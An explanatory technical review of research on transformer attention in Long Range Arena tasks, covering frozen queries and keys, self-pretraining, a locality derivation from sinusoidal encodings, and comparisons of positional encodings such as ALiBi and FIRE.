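If freezing a transformer's attention weights doesn't hurt its accuracy, the task may simply not need learned attention. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze a transformer's query and key matrices and trained it to judge whether Yelp reviews were favourable. It scored 90.86%, compared with 90.55% for an ordinary transformer. A model that mixed positions through a fixed random table, the same for every review, scored 92.56%. But this can't fully explain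 the LRA results. Self-pretraining raises the same transformers' five-task average by 18 points, so training on the labels alone must be missing much better weights.

Attention can also still change when the query and key matrices are frozen, because queries and keys depend on the vectors that enter the layer, and these change as other parts of the network learn. In a retrieval test, Dong and colleagues' model with frozen matrices answered 97% of questions correctly, while the model with the fixed table answered 11%. In language modelling, freezing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 16.1 to 21.5. Dong and colleagues report the logarithms of these figures, 2.78 and 3.07, and call the results surprisingly close. Training the matrices still clearly helps in language modelling, where the model predicts every token, but it gained nothing on most of the LRA, where a whole sequence has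 one label.

Coser and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during training. On Image, the first layer's query matrix moved 7.9 when the model learned from labels and 24.5 during self-pretraining. On Pathfinder, the distances were 48.7 and 127.6, respectively. They conclude that label training changes mainly the feed-forward networks and leaves attention closer to its starting point.

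Some of that difference arises because the feed-forward weights start out larger. On Image, the first query matrix moved by 1.7 times its starting size and the first feed-forward network by 1.8 times. On Pathfinder, the figures were 7.4 and 7.7. The difference between the tasks is more informative, because the query matrix moved much further on Pathfinder, the one task where freezing attention does harm. This suggests that labels do teach attention something there.

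### Copying only the queries and keys

Self-pretraining raises accuracy quickly at first. A single epoch increased it from 40.3% to 48% on ListOps, from 49.9% to 56% on Image and from 67% to 69% on Pathfinder. Self-pretraining also helped outside the LRA, raising average accuracy from 92.1% to 95.1% on four small datasets of hand movements and heart recordings.

To find out which weights produce the benefit, Coser and colleagues pretrained one-layer models and copied only some of the weights into new models. They set the remaining weights randomly and then trained the new models on the labels. The scores are averages over five runs.

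| Weights copied from the pretrained model | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 67.2 |
| All | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| Queries and keys only | 60.7 | 70.4 |
| All except queries and keys | 50.2 | 67.9 |

The queries and keys alone recover the whole gain, while everything else combined recovers very little. The differences on Image are many times larger than the variation between runs.

The result is less complete for Pathfinder, where self-pretraining adds 18 points with four layers but only 3 with one. The experiment doesn't show which weights are responsible for the other 15 points. Pretrained parts can also interfere with one another when only some are copied. On Image, copying the normalisation layers along with the queries and keys reduced accuracy to 52.1%, but copying the input encoder as well raised it to 64%. A bad result from a partial copy is therefore weak evidence that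 the copied part is useless.

*Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) had earlier improved the starting weights without pretraining. Trockman and Kolter noticed that in pretrained image transformers the product of the query and key matrices resembles the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. They used a formula to give new models this property, made a similar change to the value and output matrices, and trained on labels as usual. Accuracy on colour CIFAR-10 pictures, cut into 2 × 2 pixel patches, rose from 86.74% to 91.38%. Copying the attention weights and position vectors from a model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gave 91.15%.

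Labels can thus train a transformer well if attention starts in a suitable state. Unlike in the one-layer models, however, the queries and keys alone were not enough, and the full gain required both halves of the change.

### From waves to a preference for neighbours

With random queries and keys, the attention scores are all small, and softmax turns them into nearly equal weights. After self-pretraining, the largest weights lie close to the diagonal of the attention table, so each position attends mostly to itself and its neighbours. Coser and colleagues found this pattern in one-layer models for both Image and Pathfinder, though it was noisier for Image.

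An artificial task allowed a closer study of the preference for neighbours. Each sequence consists of 100 points on a noisy path that moves back and forth between two places in a plane, and the label identifies the pair of places. The model is a single attention layer. With the contents of the sequence set to zero and only the position vectors supplied, the pretrained layer still produced the diagonal pattern, in which each point attends mostly to those near it. The preference for neighbours therefore comes from how the layer uses positions, not from what the points contain.

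A little trigonometry explains how this can happen. For each frequency ω, the encoding of position p contains sin(ωp) and cos(ωp). The dot product of these two numbers with the corresponding ones for position q is

sin(ωp) sin(ωq) + cos(ωp) cos(ωq) = cos(ω(p − q))

The dot product of two sinusoidal position encodings is a sum of cosines, one for each frequency, and depends only on the distance between the positions. The cosines all equal 1 at distance zero but not at other distances, so the sum is largest when the positions coincide. A layer gets this sum as its attention score if the product of its query and key matrices leaves the position vectors roughly unchanged, which is the property that Trockman and Kolter built in. Two unrelated random matrices scramble the vectors instead. Coser and colleagues found that the pretrained query and key matrices each still looked random, and that only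 their product had a clear structure.

The query-key product can also give some frequencies more weight than others. A cosine with a wavelength of 32 positions peaks at every multiple of 32, so a layer that emphasised it could attend to the pixels directly above and below in a flattened image 32 pixels wide. Queries and keys can therefore represent nearness in the image, which is more useful than nearness in the sequence.

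In the artificial task, pretraining raised both training and test accuracy by about 10 points at the best learning rates. The advantage shrank when the models trained on the labels for 80 epochs instead of 20, so part of the advantage came from faster learning. Pretraining also used 12,000 unlabelled sequences, while only 100 sequences had labels. This favours pretraining more than the LRA comparison does, because both stages use the same examples on the LRA.

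### Why the label loss gives no signal

These experiments show what attention learns from reconstruction but not why it fails to learn the same thing from labels. Coser and colleagues offer a mathematical reason, for a single attention layer whose weights depend only on position. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to the element Xⱼ, the output at i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼXⱼ

Mean pooling averages the L outputs, and changing the order of the sums gives

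h = (1/L) Σᵢ oᵢ = (1/L) Σⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢⱼ) Xⱼ

The sum in brackets is the total attention that position j receives, which is a column sum of the attention table. The classifier takes only h as input, so its loss depends on these totals and not on which positions the attention comes from.

Now let attention start out uniform, with every weight equal to 1/L, and let training adjust it in the direction of some pattern Δ by setting the score between i and j to αΔᵢⱼ. At α = 0 there is no pattern yet. Adding the same number to a whole row of scores doesn't affect softmax, so one can assume that each row of Δ sums to zero. Differentiating softmax then gives a simple rate of change:

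daᵢⱼ/dα = Δᵢⱼ/L at α = 0

If the columns of Δ also sum to zero, the totals and h stay the same, so the derivative of the label loss is zero. The columns of a locality pattern sum to zero, except near the ends of the sequence, because each position receives more attention from its neighbours and correspondingly less from everywhere else.

Reconstruction compares each output with the element at its own position. The loss is (1/2L) Σᵢ E‖Xᵢ − oᵢ‖², where E is the average over sequences, and for the same patterns its derivative at α = 0 is

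−(1/L²) Σᵢⱼ ΔᵢⱼCᵢⱼ

Here Cᵢⱼ = E[Xᵢ·Xⱼ] measures how similar the elements at i and j tend to be. The derivative is negative if Δ favours pairs of similar elements, so gradient descent strengthens the pattern.

Four positions on a ring are enough to see this at work. Suppose that each position favours itself over the one opposite:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
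| From 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| From 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All rows and columns sum to zero. With α = 0.1, softmax turns the first row into weights of 0.276, 0.249, 0.226 and 0.249. The other rows contain the same four weights in shifted order, so each column also sums to 1, as it did under uniform attention.

Let the elements be 1, 1, −1, −1 in half of the sequences and −1, −1, 1, 1 in the other half. Under uniform attention, every output is 0. With α = 0.1, the outputs for the first kind of sequence are about 0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. Their average is still 0, so the label loss doesn't change. But each output is slightly closer to its own element, and the reconstruction loss falls from 0.5 to 0.451. The formula predicts nearly the same drop. The sum of ΔᵢⱼCᵢⱼ is 8, so the derivative is −8/16 = −0.5, and a step of 0.1 should lower the loss by 0.05.

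This example is flawed evidence about locality because every position can improve its output by copying its own element. The derivative would be −0.25 even if the four elements were unrelated. Masked pretraining hides the element that the model must predict, so the model cannot copy it.

Coser and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which no position can attend to itself. On the ring, a suitable locality pattern has the first row (0, 1, −2, 1), which favours the two neighbours over the opposite position. Its columns again sum to zero, and the label loss again has a derivative of zero. The derivative of the reconstruction loss is now

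−(1/(L − 1)²) Σᵢ≠ⱼ ΔᵢⱼCᵢⱼ = −(8/9)(c₁ − c₂)

where c₁ is the average similarity of neighbours and c₂ that of opposite positions. With unrelated elements this is zero. In the example, c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −1, so the derivative is −8/9. Reconstruction now strengthens locality only if neighbouring elements really are more alike than distant ones.

The same formula applies to positions that are related but far apart in the sequence, such as vertical neighbours in a flattened picture. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) follow the process beyond its first step. They prove that when one layer of attention starts out uniform and is trained to reconstruct hidden patches, it learns to concentrate each patch's attention on the area that patch belongs to. Patches in an area share a visual feature but don't have to be adjacent.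 The proof relies on very regular artificial images.

### Where the argument stops holding

On the ring, the column sums remain 1 however large α becomes, so the classifier receives the same average whether or not attention is local, and the label loss is completely flat. In this simplified model, then, attention doesn't learn locality from the labels partly because locality wouldn't help predict them.

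In a real transformer, a feed-forward network f processes each output before pooling. The average of f(oᵢ) depends on which positions attend to which, so locality can now help. But the first derivative is still zero under uniform attention. All the outputs are identical there, so f responds the same way to a small change at any position, and the changes still cancel. This case is more worrying for training because locality could help, but there is no initial signal towards it.

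The cancellation fails once the layer also has a residual connection. The feed-forward network then receives Xᵢ + oᵢ, which differs from position to position, so it responds to some changes more strongly than to others. Real transformers have both components, and their random starting weights don't make attention exactly uniform. Labels therefore usually provide some signal, but the proposition doesn't establish how weak it is. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* similarly warns that its result on vanishing query and key gradients holds only at the very start of training, because the embeddings receive gradients through the residual connections from the first step.

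Labels alone can teach attention to group related positions. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) prove this in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* for a one-layer model whose attention depends only on position. In their synthetic images, one group of patches consistently carries the sign of the label, while patches elsewhere carry misleading random signs. A classifier that only sums all the patches fails, but their model learns which patches belong together and classifies correctly.

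That model avoids the cancellation in two ways. It applies a nonlinear function to each output before adding them up, and each position starts with extra attention on itself, so the outputs differ from the beginning. Simple addition also cannot solve the task, so training favors learning the groups. When the patches were instead pure random noise, with labels that depended on groups of patches, the model reached a low test error without learning the groups at all. So whether labels teach spatial structure depends on the data as well as the model's design.

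Coser and colleagues present their proposition as one possible obstacle, not a full explanation, which seems right. It is exact only for a model much simpler than the ones they trained. It also assumes mean pooling, so a classifier that reads a single special token would need a separate analysis.

### Building locality in from the start

If the missing ingredient is a preference for neighbours, one could build it in and skip the pretraining. Coser and colleagues tried this with ALiBi's fixed distance penalty and with FIRE, which learns how the score should depend on distance. They also tried rotary encoding and several combinations, each with a single run:

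| Positional encoding | Image, from scratch | Image, self-pretrained | Pathfinder, from scratch | Pathfinder, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sinusoids | 50.1 | 72.2 | 67.1 | 85.06 |
| ALiBi | 56.4 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FIRE | 59.4 | 74.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Rotary | 48.7 | 74.1 | 67.9 | 71.0 |
| Sinusoids and ALiBi | 58.8 | 75.4 | 67.8 | 90.07 |
| Sinusoids and FIRE | 59.6 | 76.0 | 67.4 | 71.4 |
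| Rotary and ALiBi | 55.9 | 75.9 | 66.1 | 78.2 |

On Image, a built-in bias provides part of the benefit of pretraining. When the model is trained from scratch, ALiBi raises accuracy by 6 points and the best combination raises it by nearly 10, while self-pretraining with the original encoding adds 22. On Pathfinder, no encoding improves on the sinusoidal one by even one point without pretraining.

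ALiBi and FIRE stay at chance on Pathfinder even after pretraining. This may be because they use only the absolute distance |i − j|. Without other position information, a layer can't distinguish the previous pixel from the next one, and it has no direct information about where a pixel is in its row. Sinusoids and rotary encoding can both distinguish the two directions. Coser and colleagues suggest instead that the task needs long connections, which a fixed or badly learned bias can prevent. That explanation is less likely, because the model with both sinusoids and ALiBi has the same penalty on distance and gets the highest Pathfinder score in the table.

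In a flattened picture, ALiBi penalises attention to the pixel directly below the current one more heavily than attention to a pixel at the far end of the same row. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) recommends adding one learned vector for a pixel's row and another for its column, which it describes as a better inductive bias for Pathfinder. With self-pretraining, a model can learn which distances are useful from the pictures themselves.

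Coser and colleagues describe ALiBi's failure on Pathfinder as consistent with Zimerman and Wolf's findings, but Zimerman and Wolf left Pathfinder out of their comparison with ALiBi. Zimerman and Wolf's LaS attention scored almost 14 points higher on Pathfinder than any non-pretrained model in the table, although the models and training settings differ. Miralles-González and colleagues' transformer scored higher still, with the help of easier drawings. Self-pretraining was the only reliable solution Coser and colleagues found for Pathfinder, but others exist.

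The pretrained Pathfinder scores are also erratic. Rotary encoding reached only 71%, whereas Amos and colleagues got 94.16% from a larger rotary transformer. Some of the low scores may come from runs that needed more time, since Pathfinder takes many epochs of pretraining. Each encoding was run only once, so ALiBi's 5-point gain over sinusoids alone could be due to chance.

### Optimisation or generalisation

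Zimerman and Wolf had attributed the transformer's low LRA scores to poor generalisation. Coser and colleagues mostly blamed optimisation, in particular the failure to learn useful queries and keys. They also pretrained some Image models on Pathfinder drawings and some Pathfinder models on the photographs from Image. Each cell gives training accuracy first and held-out accuracy second.

| Model | From scratch | Pretrained on the same task | Pretrained on the other task |
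|---|---|---|---|
| Image, one layer | 69 / 48 | 93 / 60 | 84 / 56 |
| Image, three layers | 88 / 50 | 96 / 72 | 97 / 57 |
| Pathfinder, one layer | 67 / 67 | 77 / 70 | 85 / 68 |
| Pathfinder, four layers | 83 / 67 | 97 / 85 | 91 / 68 |

Results from the one-layer models support the optimisation account. The Image model classifies 69% of its own training pictures correctly when trained from scratch and 93% when it starts from pretrained weights, so it has the capacity to fit them, but training from scratch fails to use it. On Pathfinder, the one-layer model does equally badly on training and held-out drawings, which rules out overfitting as the cause of its low score.

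The deeper models, by contrast, are overfitting, as Zimerman and Wolf said. The three-layer Image model trained from scratch correctly classifies 88% of its training pictures but only 50% of held-out ones. The two extra layers raised training accuracy by 19 points but held-out accuracy by only 2. The four-layer Pathfinder model gained 16 points on its training drawings and none on new ones.

Pretraining on the other task's pictures shows that what a model learns in pretraining matters more than how easily it can then fit the labels. After this pretraining, the three-layer Image model reaches 97% accuracy on its training pictures, slightly more than after pretraining on Image's own pictures, yet its held-out accuracy is 15 points lower. On Pathfinder, the one-layer model fits its training drawings better after pretraining on photographs than after pretraining on Pathfinder drawings, but it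 does worse on new drawings. Although several of the larger runs used a single seed, gaps of this size are unlikely to be noise.

The two diagnoses are compatible if they describe successive stages of one failure. In the first stage, training on labels alone doesn't find an attention pattern that connects related positions. In the second, a shallow network can't fit its training examples, while a deeper one fits many of them in a way that doesn't generalise. A built-in preference for nearby positions and self-pretraining both address the first stage by giving attention a useful pattern before the network starts to memorise.
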